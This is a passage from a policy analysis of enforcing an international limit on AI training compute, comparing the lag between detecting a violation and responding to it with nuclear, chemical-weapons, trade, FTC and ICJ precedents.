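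Other breaches were clear by 10 November 2003, when ElBaradei reported that Iran had failed over many years to declare nuclear material and the places where it had processed and stored it. The IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors deplored the concealment that month, but did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until 24 September 2005, when it voted 22 to one with 12 abstentions. The resolution, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards, September 24, 2005* (2005), refers to the November 2003 report for the breaches, so the board had had the facts for 22 months when it voted.

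The board still did not report Iran to the Security Council when it made this finding. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* notes that the resolution did not specify when or under what circumstances the board would do so, and that the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, spoke of giving Iran another opportunity. On 4 February 2006, the board voted to report Iran, and the United Nations' *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* passed the agency's reports and resolutions to the Security Council.

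Ten more months went by in New York. In March the Security Council asked Iran to suspend enrichment and requested a report within 30 days, as the IAEA's chronology shows. At the end of July it demanded the suspension and gave Iran a month. It adopted sanctions on 23 December 2006, after what UN News' *Security Council imposes sanctions on Iran over uranium enrichment* (2006) calls "months of intensive negotiations". From disclosure to sanctions, the case took 1,591 days:

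| Stage | End date | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the first visit | 21 February 2003 | 190 |
| Visit to the report on the breaches | 10 November 2003 | 262 |
| Report to the finding of non-compliance | 24 September 2005 | 684 |
| Finding to the vote to report Iran to the Security Council | 4 February 2006 | 133 |
| Vote to the first sanctions | 23 December 2006 | 322 |

More than 70% of the time passed after the technical staff reported the breaches. A developer could have completed ten consecutive 146-day frontier training runs in the same period.

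Iran enriched uranium for only part of this period. In November 2003 it agreed to suspend enrichment, and a year later it accepted a broader suspension while it negotiated with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Most of its visible progress came after that arrangement broke down. It restarted a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan in August 2005 and began removing the IAEA's seals at Natanz in January 2006. Kerr noted in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* that Iran had recently accelerated its enrichment work while Iranian and Russian officials claimed progress on a compromise. In April 2006, when the case was already before the Security Council, the Iranian government announced that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors.

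The sanctions blocked trade in sensitive nuclear equipment and froze the assets of people and organisations in the programme. China's representative described them as limited and reversible. They did not stop enrichment, and the Security Council was still adding measures in June 2010. If the enforcement lag includes the time until a measure works, it was considerably longer than 1,591 days.

### North Korea and Syria

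The IAEA quickly found North Korea in non-compliance, but sanctions were slow to follow. In 1992 its inspectors discovered that the country's plutonium declarations did not match their samples, and intelligence from member states pointed to undeclared sites. The agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged it to accept inspections. On 1 April the agency's Board of Governors found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to admit the inspectors but imposed no penalty.

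The United States instead negotiated the Agreed Framework of October 1994, under which North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until late 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the treaty and extracted plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods that the inspectors had been monitoring. It tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Security Council imposed the first sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme, thirteen and a half years after the IAEA's finding.

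In 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) polices. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syria's air force dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in late March 2017. In April 2017, a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed dozens of people. A joint panel of the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for that attack within seven months, but Russia vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, and the panel closed in November 2017.

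Nobody then had the authority to say who was responsible for an attack. In June 2018 the parties to the convention voted to give the OPCW's staff that authority. A new team began work in 2019 and published its first report, on Ltamenah, in April 2020. In July the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and production sites, and Syria did not comply. The conference of all the parties suspended Syria's voting rights on 21 April 2021, four years after the attacks. According to later OPCW findings, the Syrian air force had used chlorine at least twice more during those four years, including at Douma in April 2018, where it killed 43 people.

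### Whether better rules would have helped

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, anticipated cases like these in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments debating a ban on nuclear tests were concentrating on how to detect secret ones, but Iklé thought detection would not be enough. He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. A government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" may cheat even if it is likely to be caught.

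Roberts recounts that Iklé found weaknesses in most of the possible reactions to a treaty violation. People around the world soon forget violations. The injured country may not want to endanger larger policies over a violation that has already happened. Economic sanctions impress cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and are hard to sustain. A military build-up that merely restores the situation before the treaty leaves the violator no worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé concluded that only reactions that went further would deter violations, and those require the injured country to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race.

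Iklé's example, a nuclear test, resembles the shortest training runs because it is over by the time anyone detects it, so only deterrence can prevent it. A frontier run lasts for months, so a government that has failed to deter it may still be able to interrupt it. The speed of the reaction therefore matters in a way it did not for Iklé.

Roberts re-examined Iklé's argument forty years later and found that governments had built much of what was missing in Iklé's time, including standing inspectorates, special commissions and an established role for the Security Council. He also reported that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to an agreement. But he saw a new difficulty in treaties with many members, because a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance,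 as did East Asian states in restoring Iraq's. Roberts thought the outlook depended on whether the major powers had enough at stake in arms control to cooperate.

If he and Iklé are right, deadlines and voting rules may matter little, because governments that want to act will do so quickly under almost any procedure, and the rest will find reasons to wait. Much of the record supports this. The Security Council sanctioned North Korea five days after it tested a bomb, under the same rules that had produced no sanctions since 1993. The IAEA's board also acted quickly when Iran restarted conversion at Isfahan on 8 August 2005, adopting a resolution three days later. It had already passed six others on Iran since September 2003, so it had had many chances to find Iran non-compliant. After the board made that finding, the European negotiators and the United States backed off from a vote to refer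 the case to the Security Council, according to Security Council Report (2006), an organisation that follows the Council's work.

The 817-day delay between the report on Iran's breaches and the vote to refer it to the UN Security Council was mostly due to governments choosing talks over sanctions. That choice made some sense, because Iran had suspended enrichment for much of that time and inspectors could verify this. Without a suspension, the same delay would have let Iran continue its work. Stricter deadlines for the board might have ended the talks earlier, but they could not have made governments prefer sanctions.

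Other delays had more to do with the rules. The IAEA waited 190 days to visit Natanz because it needed an invitation. MIRI's drafts provide a right of access within 24 hours, which would have removed most of that wait if Iran had respected it. In Syria's case, the penalty came 49 months after the attacks, and about 29 of those months passed between the closure of the joint panel and its successor's first report. A majority of governments wanted an investigation and eventually voted for one, but the delay arose because one country could close the existing panel and the others had to create a replacement. A permanent investigative body that no single state could shut down would have avoided that delay.

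The ten months that the Security Council spent on Iran lie somewhere in between. Russia and China had abstained on the non-compliance finding, and each could veto sanctions. When the measures passed, Russia's representative spoke of long and difficult consultations. The two governments were reluctant for political reasons, but the voting rule made everyone else wait for them. Their reluctance had not prevented the finding at the IAEA, where neither has a veto.

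A council's procedure cannot make its members willing to act, but it determines which unwilling members can prevent action. In MIRI's report draft, either member of the council can do so, including the accused. In the book draft, eight members could make a finding over the opposition of the other seven, but an indifferent majority could still block it.

It is uncertain how willing governments would be to impose sanctions in an AI case. Scher and colleagues expect parties to take violations seriously because superintelligence anywhere would threaten all of them, which would avoid the regional indifference that Roberts describes. But governments have less reason to act against a run that has just passed 10^24 FLOP, since the resulting model may be harmless, and a government that does not want to confront an ally or a large trading partner could reasonably point this out. Because the ceiling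 is low, governments would have to impose costly measures when the violation looks least serious.

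## What a penalty can still do after the run is finished

A council that decides on a sanction after the violator has finished training can no longer prevent the model from being trained. The sanction may still limit what the violator does with the model, and it may deter other governments from trying the same thing. Whether it can do either depends on how much the violator still needs from other countries and on whether the penalty can outweigh what the violator gained from the run.

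### What the violator still needs

A penalty mostly can't remove the weights, because the violator can copy them within hours and nobody can prove that no copy is left. Hardware is easier to take away. A trillion-parameter model needs about 25 H100s to run, so a violator with 100,000 H100s could run 4,000 copies at once. If the council made the violator give up all but 1,000 chips, it could run only 40.

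Limiting how many copies of the model the violator can run would matter a great deal for uses that depend on volume, such as selling it to millions of customers or putting thousands of copies to work on research. It would matter much less for finding weaknesses in another country's computer systems, since a few copies might be enough. Cutting off the electricity has the same limitation. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, 100,000 chips draw 100 megawatts, and governments can find and disconnect a site of that size, but 25 chips draw only about as much as ten electric kettles.

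Taking the chips also makes the next model harder to build. With 1,000 H100s left, the violator would need 40 years for another run the size of Grok 4's. But it could keep improving the model it already has, because 1,000 chips can reach the post-training ceiling in MIRI's report draft, 10^23 FLOP, in about three days.

An export ban on chips works more slowly than confiscation because it stops the violator from buying new hardware, while the chips already installed keep running for years. The ban therefore mainly affects later models, and it has less effect if the violator can make its own chips.

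Losing access to foreign markets would hurt a company that trained the model to sell it. Other governments could forbid their banks and businesses from dealing with the company, which might destroy most of the model's commercial value. But a government that trained the model for its army or intelligence services has no customers to lose. And if the violator publishes the weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, anyone with enough chips can use the model, so restrictions on the violator no longer contain the model. A violator that expects to lose its chips might even publish the weights in revenge, or give a copy to an ally.

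### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies delete finished models because the companies had no right to use the training data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) traces it to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. According to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, the firm had to destroy algorithms it had derived from consumers' information without the necessary notice and consent.

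Before then, the FTC had often made companies delete only the data. When it accused Google and YouTube of breaking a children's privacy law, for example, the companies kept the algorithms they had trained on the disputed data, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). A company that deletes the data but not the model keeps most of what it gained, as the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Proposes Precedent-Setting Face Recognition Settlement* points out.

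The best-documented deletion was carried out by Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the app recognised faces by default although the company had told users otherwise, and that the company had kept photos from closed accounts. In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum ninety days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data. The company, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had done so. The law firm Mintz (2024) takes this as evidence that FTC orders do lead companies to destroy algorithms, and lists three later settlements with the same remedy. One of them, with the weight-loss company WW and its subsidiary Kurbo, also included a $1.5 million penalty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

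An AI agreement could borrow the broad wording of the Everalbum order and prohibit anything developed "in whole or in part" from a prohibited model. Otherwise, a violator could use the prohibited weights to train a successor, or train a smaller model on their output, and then delete only the original weights. But the agreement would need a different legal basis. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, distinguishes deletion orders based on a company's data from those based on how it used a model. Under a limit on training, the offence would be exceeding the permitted amount of computation, even if the data were lawful and nobody had used the model yet.

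The Everalbum case gives much less reason to expect that a government would comply. Everalbum agreed to the order in a settlement, and Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse* notes that it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. American courts could have punished the company for lying about the deletion. The evidence that it complied is its own report. Inspectors could watch a hostile government wipe the disks in a data centre, but a trillion-parameter model is two terabytes, so a copy would fit on a pocket-sized drive. A deletion order is more useful against a company that serves the model to customers, because they would notice if the company kept serving it.

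A violator that still has its chips can also train the model again. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, wrote that large companies can absorb the loss of a model or two and rebuild them within days or weeks. A violator with 10,000 H100s could replace a deleted model at the report draft's ceiling within days, but replacing one the size of Grok 4 would take years. So a deletion order on its own does little against small violations, and the council would have to combine it with control of the chips.

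### How large a penalty has to be

The FTC did not fine Everalbum. Had Everalbum known in advance that it would certainly lose the model, it would have had no reason to train it. But if companies get caught only half the time, an order that merely takes back the gain leaves the average violator ahead. The usual condition for deterrence is:

probability of the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the violation

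If a prohibited model is worth $10 billion to its owner and the chance of a penalty is 50%, the penalty has to cost the owner more than $20 billion. At 10%, it has to cost more than $100 billion.

In *The Remedy Gap* (2011), legal scholar Rachel Brewster distinguishes between the penalty needed to deter a government from committing a violation and the smaller one needed to make it stop a violation already under way. A penalty only has to exceed what the government is still gaining from a violation to end it, but deterrence requires a penalty that outweighs everything the government expects to gain over the violation's whole life. A sanction can therefore be large enough to end one violation but too small to prevent the next.

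Brewster also doubts that governments weigh distant penalties as a company would. A company can set money aside for damages it expects to pay in five years, but a government that expects to lose office before then may leave the penalty to its successor. The penalty in the formula is therefore the penalty as it appears to the leaders who order the run, and a delay can make it appear much smaller.

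A late penalty can also use evidence that emerges too late to stop the run. An engineer may defect three years afterwards, or the violator's use of the model may reveal that it exists. If only a third of secret runs are discovered before they finish but most are discovered eventually, violators are more likely to face a penalty that still hurts them after completion than one that works only before it.

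The advantage disappears if the finished model protects its owner from penalties. A government might use the model to break into the computer systems of countries that threaten it, or to build weapons that make those countries cautious. It might also make other countries' businesses so dependent on the model that their governments would not want to cut off access. In the extreme case, only violators caught before they finish can be penalized. To deter violations, the penalty must then exceed the gain multiplied by the chance of finishing and divided by the chance of being caught first. If the two chances are equal, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. The penalty must be more than nine times the gain if 90% of violators finish and more than 99 times if 99% do, and no penalty is large enough if all of them finish.

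It is hard to know how much protection a model would give its owner. Nuclear weapons have given North Korea some protection against invasion but have not spared it economic sanctions, so protection can be partial. A model trained with just over 10^24 FLOP would give no protection, because better models are already public. Late penalties should therefore work fairly well against the least dangerous violations and less well as the models become more powerful. If MIRI's staff are right that nobody could control a superintelligence, penalizing its owner after training would be pointless, because the owner would be no safer than anyone else.

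### When stopping is enough to avoid the penalty

Deterrence also fails if a violator can escape punishment by stopping. Brewster argues that the World Trade Organization (WTO) has this problem. Its members need permission to retaliate against illegal trade barriers. A complainant must first consult the accused government for 60 days and can then ask for a panel of three arbitrators, whose ruling either side may appeal. If the complainant wins, the other government gets a reasonable period to comply, typically up to 15 months. A second panel may then have to decide whether that government has complied, and either side may appeal that ruling too. The complainant can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising its own tariffs, only after these steps.

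Under WTO rules, retaliation may only match the harm that a violation is still causing, and it has to end when the violation ends. A government can therefore keep an illegal measure in place for years, withdraw it shortly before retaliation begins, and face no penalty for the harm it has done. Brewster calls the missing penalty for those years the remedy gap. She concludes that the WTO's formal sanctions cannot deter violations, because a government can always avoid them by complying at the end.

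When governments designed the procedure, they expected the first ruling, including an appeal, to take about a year. Brewster's figures show how much longer it took, counting from the creation of the panel to the adoption of the final report:

| Period | First ruling, with appeal | Ruling on compliance, with appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 16.7 months | 7.8 months |
| 2000–2004 | 19.6 months | 12.1 months |
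| 2005–2009 | 24.9 months | 16.2 months |

In a dispute over American cotton subsidies, Brazil waited six and a half years after the panel was composed for permission to retaliate. Some of the delay comes from complicated cases, but governments have also learned to use the procedure to stall. The first request for a compliance panel came in December 1998, and within a year the WTO had set up four more. Brewster also suggests that the remedy gap explains why complainants win about 80% of appeals. A government benefiting from a tariff has little reason to settle early, even if it expects to lose, unless the complainant compensates it.

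The American steel tariffs show that a violation can go unpunished for a long time and that a credible threat can then end it quickly. The United States imposed the tariffs in March 2002, and the European Communities and other governments challenged them at the WTO almost immediately. A panel ruled against the tariffs in July 2003. The Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, upheld the ruling on 10 November, and the United States withdrew the tariffs in early December. By then they had protected American steelmakers for more than 20 months, and WTO rules did not require the United States to pay for the harm to foreign producers during that time.

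The tariffs ended as soon as they did because the United States had defended them as safeguards, temporary barriers that WTO rules permit when a surge of imports threatens serious injury to a domestic industry. If the WTO rejects a safeguard, the affected governments may retaliate almost at once, without waiting for a compliance panel or for arbitration over the amount. This made Europe's threat to retaliate credible in November 2003. The American government said that economic circumstances had changed, though it also noted that withdrawing the tariffs had averted a trade war.

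Brewster concludes that the United States could have kept the tariffs longer if it had broken the rules without claiming an excuse. The tariffs could have stayed until the spring of 2005 without any retaliation if the United States had received four months to comply, as she estimates for an earlier dispute over wheat gluten, and if a compliance panel and an appeal had taken 12.1 months, the average at the time.

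The WTO's usual rule, which requires a government to end a violation but not to remedy past harm, would work worse in an AI agreement. Foreign producers regain their market when a government withdraws a tariff, but a government that ends a training run still has the weights. If the run finished before the council met, there is nothing left to stop, and the government could comply fully by promising not to do it again. The WTO faced a similar problem in 2000 over a one-time subsidy that Australia had paid to a maker of car leather. The panel ordered a remedy for the past violation. WTO members generally criticised the decision, and when Brewster wrote, no other panel had done the same.

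To deter runs that would finish before sanctions arrive, an AI agreement would need a penalty that covers past conduct and stays in force after the violator stops. Brewster shows for trade that adding past harm to the calculation is not enough, because if stopping still cancels the whole penalty, a government that plans to stop in time can ignore its size. But she also sees drawbacks in punishing governments that have already complied. If complying no longer spares them the penalty, they have less reason to comply quickly, and some may avoid lawful policies for fear of losing a case. She prefers orders that suspend the disputed policy at the start of a case. That caution about lawful policies would matter less for AI if it only led developers to stay well below the ceiling, which supporters of the agreement would probably welcome.

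### Why governments chose lenient remedies

A possible reply to Brewster is that lenient remedies keep governments in the system. States join agreements voluntarily, and a state that has to pay for every past mistake may refuse to join or may leave when it loses a case. In *Remedies and Compliance*, Vidigal (2022) makes the related argument that trade remedies are meant to give the two sides an objective basis for renegotiating and to stop a dispute from escalating into uncontrolled retaliation, not to compensate for the past.

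The record gives this view some support. By the end of 2019, WTO members had filed 535 requests for consultations and panels had issued 205 original reports, but only 14 disputes had reached arbitration over retaliation. Vidigal infers that members resolved more than 90% of disputes satisfactorily without it. Complainants refrained from retaliating in more than 70% of the cases in which the WTO authorised it. Governments also seem to find this kind of remedy useful, since they have put it into nearly every other trade agreement, although many of these allow much less time to comply.

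These figures leave Brewster's complaint unresolved, because they count a dispute that ended in compliance after four years as a success. Lenient remedies also did not secure the support of the largest members. The Appellate Body stopped working in late 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Still, the concern about membership applies to AI, because a government that expects a severe penalty for a finished run has a reason to give notice and leave. The draft agreement in MIRI's report would keep that government bound for another twelve months, which is enough time for the council to act but also enough for a second frontier run.

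The compromise seems reasonable for trade, since most of the harm stops when the violation does. An AI agreement could treat mistakes the same way. If a developer exceeded the ceiling by accident, reported it and handed over the weights before anyone used them, forgiveness would encourage others to report too. But a government that hides a run and keeps the model has not undone anything, and forgiving it would only show others that they could do the same.

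### How much detection deterrence needs

Gan's model of a pause between two countries also shows how likely detection must be for a threatened response to deter. The follower starts six months behind the leader and needs 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumes. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan sets the restart time to zero in his main example, so the window is 12 months.

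He then assigns each outcome a value, the same for both countries:

| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances alone, and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

The values come from assumptions about what a country could gain or lose. Surviving is worth 1. Full control over the future is worth 4, and the countries split it equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's value, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 90% of 3 (1 for surviving and 2 for its half of control), minus 0.2, or 2.5.

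A country that cheats successfully gains 0.7 compared with pausing. If the other country discovers the programme in time, it restarts its own, and the cheater ends up in a race worth 1.0. Timely discovery therefore lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, about three times what it hoped to gain. At a 32% chance of timely discovery, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as pausing, and any higher chance makes cheating the worse choice.

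If discovery is equally likely at any moment, a 32% chance within 12 months implies a rate of 0.0319 discoveries a month. At that rate, a secret programme would take 31 months to discover on average, far longer than the 12-month window. If a government tried anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds or valued control more than Gan assumes, it would succeed 68% of the time.

Preventing most attempts would take six times as much monitoring. The countries would need 0.19 findings a month to keep successful breakouts to 10% of attempts. In Gan's example, they would not accept that much monitoring, because pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing and the burden of monitoring cancels that gain once the rate reaches 0.056 findings a month. Even at that rate, they would catch only 49% of attempts in time. An agreement can therefore deter a calculating government and still be a poor safeguard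 against one that is reckless or badly informed.

As the window shrinks during the pause, deterrence needs more monitoring and the agreement becomes less valuable:

| Time since the pause began | Response window | Findings needed per month | Value of pausing after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 months | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 24 months | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

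If the countries kept the original monitoring rate, the chance of timely discovery would fall from 32% to 24% after one year and 17% after two, and cheating would become worthwhile. They can monitor more closely for a while, but after two years a monitored pause is worth 0.70, less than the 1.0 from racing. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.

A delay between the finding and the response makes this date earlier. The agreement lasts 14.8 months with a one-month delay and 10.9 months with a two-month delay. The optimistic council procedure described earlier takes 39 days, so if the leader had to wait for the council before restarting, the agreement would last between 11 and 15 months.

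Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he takes the lead, the catch-up time and the risks in his development scenario from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His results are sensitive to these inputs. When he replaces his assumed catastrophe risks with those from the scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower knows it. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If the follower has as much computation as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's standard monitoring cost the agreement never becomes worthwhile. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, so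 his model leaves out the kind of arguments over evidence that delayed the Iranian case.

A threat to resume development is more credible than a threat of sanctions, because the leader in the main example gains by restarting (a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6), while governments that impose sanctions usually lose trade. But restarting also doubles the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 40% in Gan's numbers, so the leader punishes the violator by endangering everyone. A council would presumably prefer a penalty that doesn't raise that risk.

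Gan's numbers also roughly indicate how severe such a penalty would have to be. If sanctions reduced the value of a successful breakout by 1.0 instead of 2.2, the chance of punishment would have to be 70%. If only discoveries within the 12-month window counted, reaching that chance would take 0.1 findings a month, nearly twice what the countries would pay for. If the sanctions still hurt after the follower had caught up, later discoveries would count too, and the original monitoring rate would produce a 70% chance within about 38 months. A late sanction could then deter, provided the finished model did not protect the violator and its leaders cared about a penalty that might be three years away.

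## Interim measures that stop a run before the case is decided

Courts that need years to decide a case can order the parties to leave things as they are in the meantime. Depending on the court, this order is called an interim measure, a provisional measure or a preliminary injunction. In an AI agreement, it would stop a suspected training run while the council investigated whether the run was prohibited. The enforcement lag would end with the interim order, and the council could take longer to decide the case.

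Unlike a sanction, an interim measure comes before any finding of guilt, lasts only until the case ends and must be reversible. Alexianu (2024) stresses the lack of a finding in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even If Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*, which discusses an order issued in January 2024 by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, after South Africa accused Israel of genocide in Gaza. The judges decided only that they appeared to have jurisdiction, that the rights South Africa wanted to protect were plausible, and that those rights needed urgent protection. A plausible claim can still be unlikely to succeed. In a dispute between Equatorial Guinea and France, the court granted Equatorial Guinea interim measures but later ruled for France.

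A training run is well suited to a temporary halt because the developer can save a checkpoint and resume from it if the council clears the run. After a wrongful halt, the developer would lose time and money but no finished work. An order to delete the weights would not qualify as an interim measure, because the developer could not get them back if it won the case.

### What a complainant would have to show

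Before ordering interim measures, courts usually require a plausible case, urgency, harm that no later remedy could repair, and an order proportionate to the harm it would prevent. The ICJ traditionally applied a five-part test. A post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, criticises the court for now applying the parts selectively, which makes its orders harder to predict. An AI agreement could avoid some of this unpredictability by specifying how each requirement applies to a training run.

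The evidence needed to make a case plausible would depend on the site. MIRI's report draft prohibits any cluster of more than 16 H100s outside a declared facility, regardless of how the chips are used. At an undeclared site, the complainant would therefore only need credible evidence that the chips are there, such as shipping records or satellite images of cooling equipment. At a declared site the chips are legal, so the complainant would need evidence about their use, such as chip-hours that the operator can't explain.

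A case is urgent if the harm could occur before the final decision. A run on 1,000 H100s reaches the report draft's ceiling in 29 days, and the council procedure takes 39 under optimistic assumptions, so any suspected run of that size would be urgent from the first day. The council would have to judge urgency by the first checkpoint that could do real damage, which may come well before the end of a run. A 146-day frontier run discovered on day ten could therefore be urgent, even if the council would reach its decision before the run ended.

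The harm from a dangerous model is irreparable because nobody can recall copied weights. This argument is weak for a model that barely exceeds the ceiling. The agreement could avoid disputes over this by presuming irreparable harm whenever a run passes a certain size.

Whether the order is proportionate depends on how much it shuts down. If inspectors at a declared site can tell one job from another, they could stop the suspected run and let the other chips keep serving customers. If they cannot, they might have to switch off the whole site first, then let parts of it restart as they establish what each part was doing.

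### What an order would contain, and who could issue it

An order would have to seal the checkpoints as well as switch off the machines. For instance, the checkpoints could be encrypted with two keys, one for the developer and one for the technical body, so that neither could use them alone. The order would also forbid the developer to move chips or storage devices, cut the site's outside network connections, and require the operator to preserve its records and admit inspectors. The developer would have to declare any copies it had already made, although inspectors could not be sure the list was complete.

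Ideally, the developer would learn of the order only when it takes effect. Copying a checkpoint takes only hours, so even a day's notice would let the developer move it. National courts sometimes issue a very short initial order without hearing the defendant, then hold the hearing immediately afterwards. An AI agreement could do the same. For example, the head of the technical body might order a three-day halt. After hearing both sides, a standing panel of three arbitrators might extend it to 30 days, and only the council could extend it further. Each order would expire unless renewed, and the panel would review it again once the inspectors reported.

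The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body pause a monitored run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. A pause needs no council vote and has no fixed end, but the body can order one only if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour in the model. The stated grounds do not include suspicion that the developer lied about the size of the run. The technical body must also receive 14 days' notice of every transfer of AI chips and approve it, so it could keep the hardware at a declared site in place by withholding approval.

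The other emergency power belongs to the Director-General, who heads the technical body and can change the FLOP thresholds at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If researchers discovered a training method that made small runs dangerous, the Director-General could lower the ceiling for everyone the same day. The power would help less against a particular violator, because a developer secretly exceeding 10^24 FLOP is already breaking the rules and a lower ceiling does not shut down its machines. Without the council's approval, the change could also lapse before the case is decided, since the procedure takes 39 days even on an optimistic estimate.

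Neither power clearly covers an undeclared site. The draft's duty to halt a prohibited run on discovery helps only when a company has deceived its government. If the government is behind the run, someone else would have to order the halt, and the draft does not specify who could do so before the council acts. The council members' veto would also let China or the United States cancel an order against its own data centre. An interim power would be useful against either country only if it were exempt from that veto, at least for the first few days.

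### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission already has some power over finished models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (those that can perform many tasks). Under Article 93, it may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

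The Commission can act under Article 93 without first finding that the provider has broken the law. The measure must be necessary and appropriate, and the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but in an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. These measures therefore resemble interim relief in some respects, but the AI Act does not call them that and gives them no expiry date. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, expressly allows interim measures against large online platforms.

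The powers would do little to stop a training run, because they mainly concern whether a model is available on the European market, and the Act generally exempts research and development before that point. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will pass it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches that threshold in 2.9 days, and a developer that waited until it had crossed the threshold could keep training for two weeks before the notice was due. The Commission might be able to require a pause in further training of a model already on sale as a way of reducing risk, but Article 93 does not mention such a pause.

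### How fast the International Court of Justice has acted

In LaGrand, the ICJ ruled that its interim orders are binding, but the order it had issued in that case, within about a day of Germany's request, failed to prevent the harm. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death without telling them of their right to contact the German consulate. It executed Karl on 24 February 1999. Germany went to the court on 2 March, the day before Walter's scheduled execution. On 3 March the judges ordered the United States to do everything it could to postpone the execution, but Arizona executed Walter that day.

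American lawyers had argued that the order was not binding. In June 2001, more than two years after Walter LaGrand was executed, the court ruled that it was. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that its power to issue such orders exists to protect the rights its final judgment will determine, so the orders must bind the parties.

Later orders took longer, though far less time than a final judgment:

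| Case | Request | First interim order | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany v. United States (LaGrand) | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | 1 |
| Gambia v. Myanmar | 11 November 2019 | 23 January 2020 | 73 |
| Ukraine v. Russia | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 |
| South Africa v. Israel | 29 December 2023 | 26 January 2024 | 28 |

Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The court rejected Myanmar's objections to its jurisdiction in July 2022 and held hearings on the substance in January 2026, according to Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict*. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the court ruled on 19 November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide. The interim order had taken 73 days and the judgment 2,565. South Africa's case against Israel will take at least five years, because Israel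 has until May 2029 to file its last written pleading, according to allAfrica's *Presidency Notes Latest ICJ Order in South Africa's Genocide Case Against Israel*. The interim orders remain in force in the meantime.

An AI council that acted as quickly as in the Ukrainian or South African order could stop a frontier run if another government complained within the first few months. It would need to learn of a 29-day run almost immediately, and it would always miss the 2.9-day run on 10,000 chips. An order that took three days would leave 143 days to detect a frontier run. On Gan's assumption about discovery, the council would then have a 90% chance of stopping the run if detection took 62 days on average. Under the optimistic council procedure, the same chance would require an average of 46 days. For the 29-day run, the average would have to be 11 days even with a three-day order. The gain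 over the optimistic procedure is modest, but past cases give little reason to expect a council to complete the full procedure that quickly. If the full procedure took six months, even the frontier run would finish first unless an interim measure stopped it.

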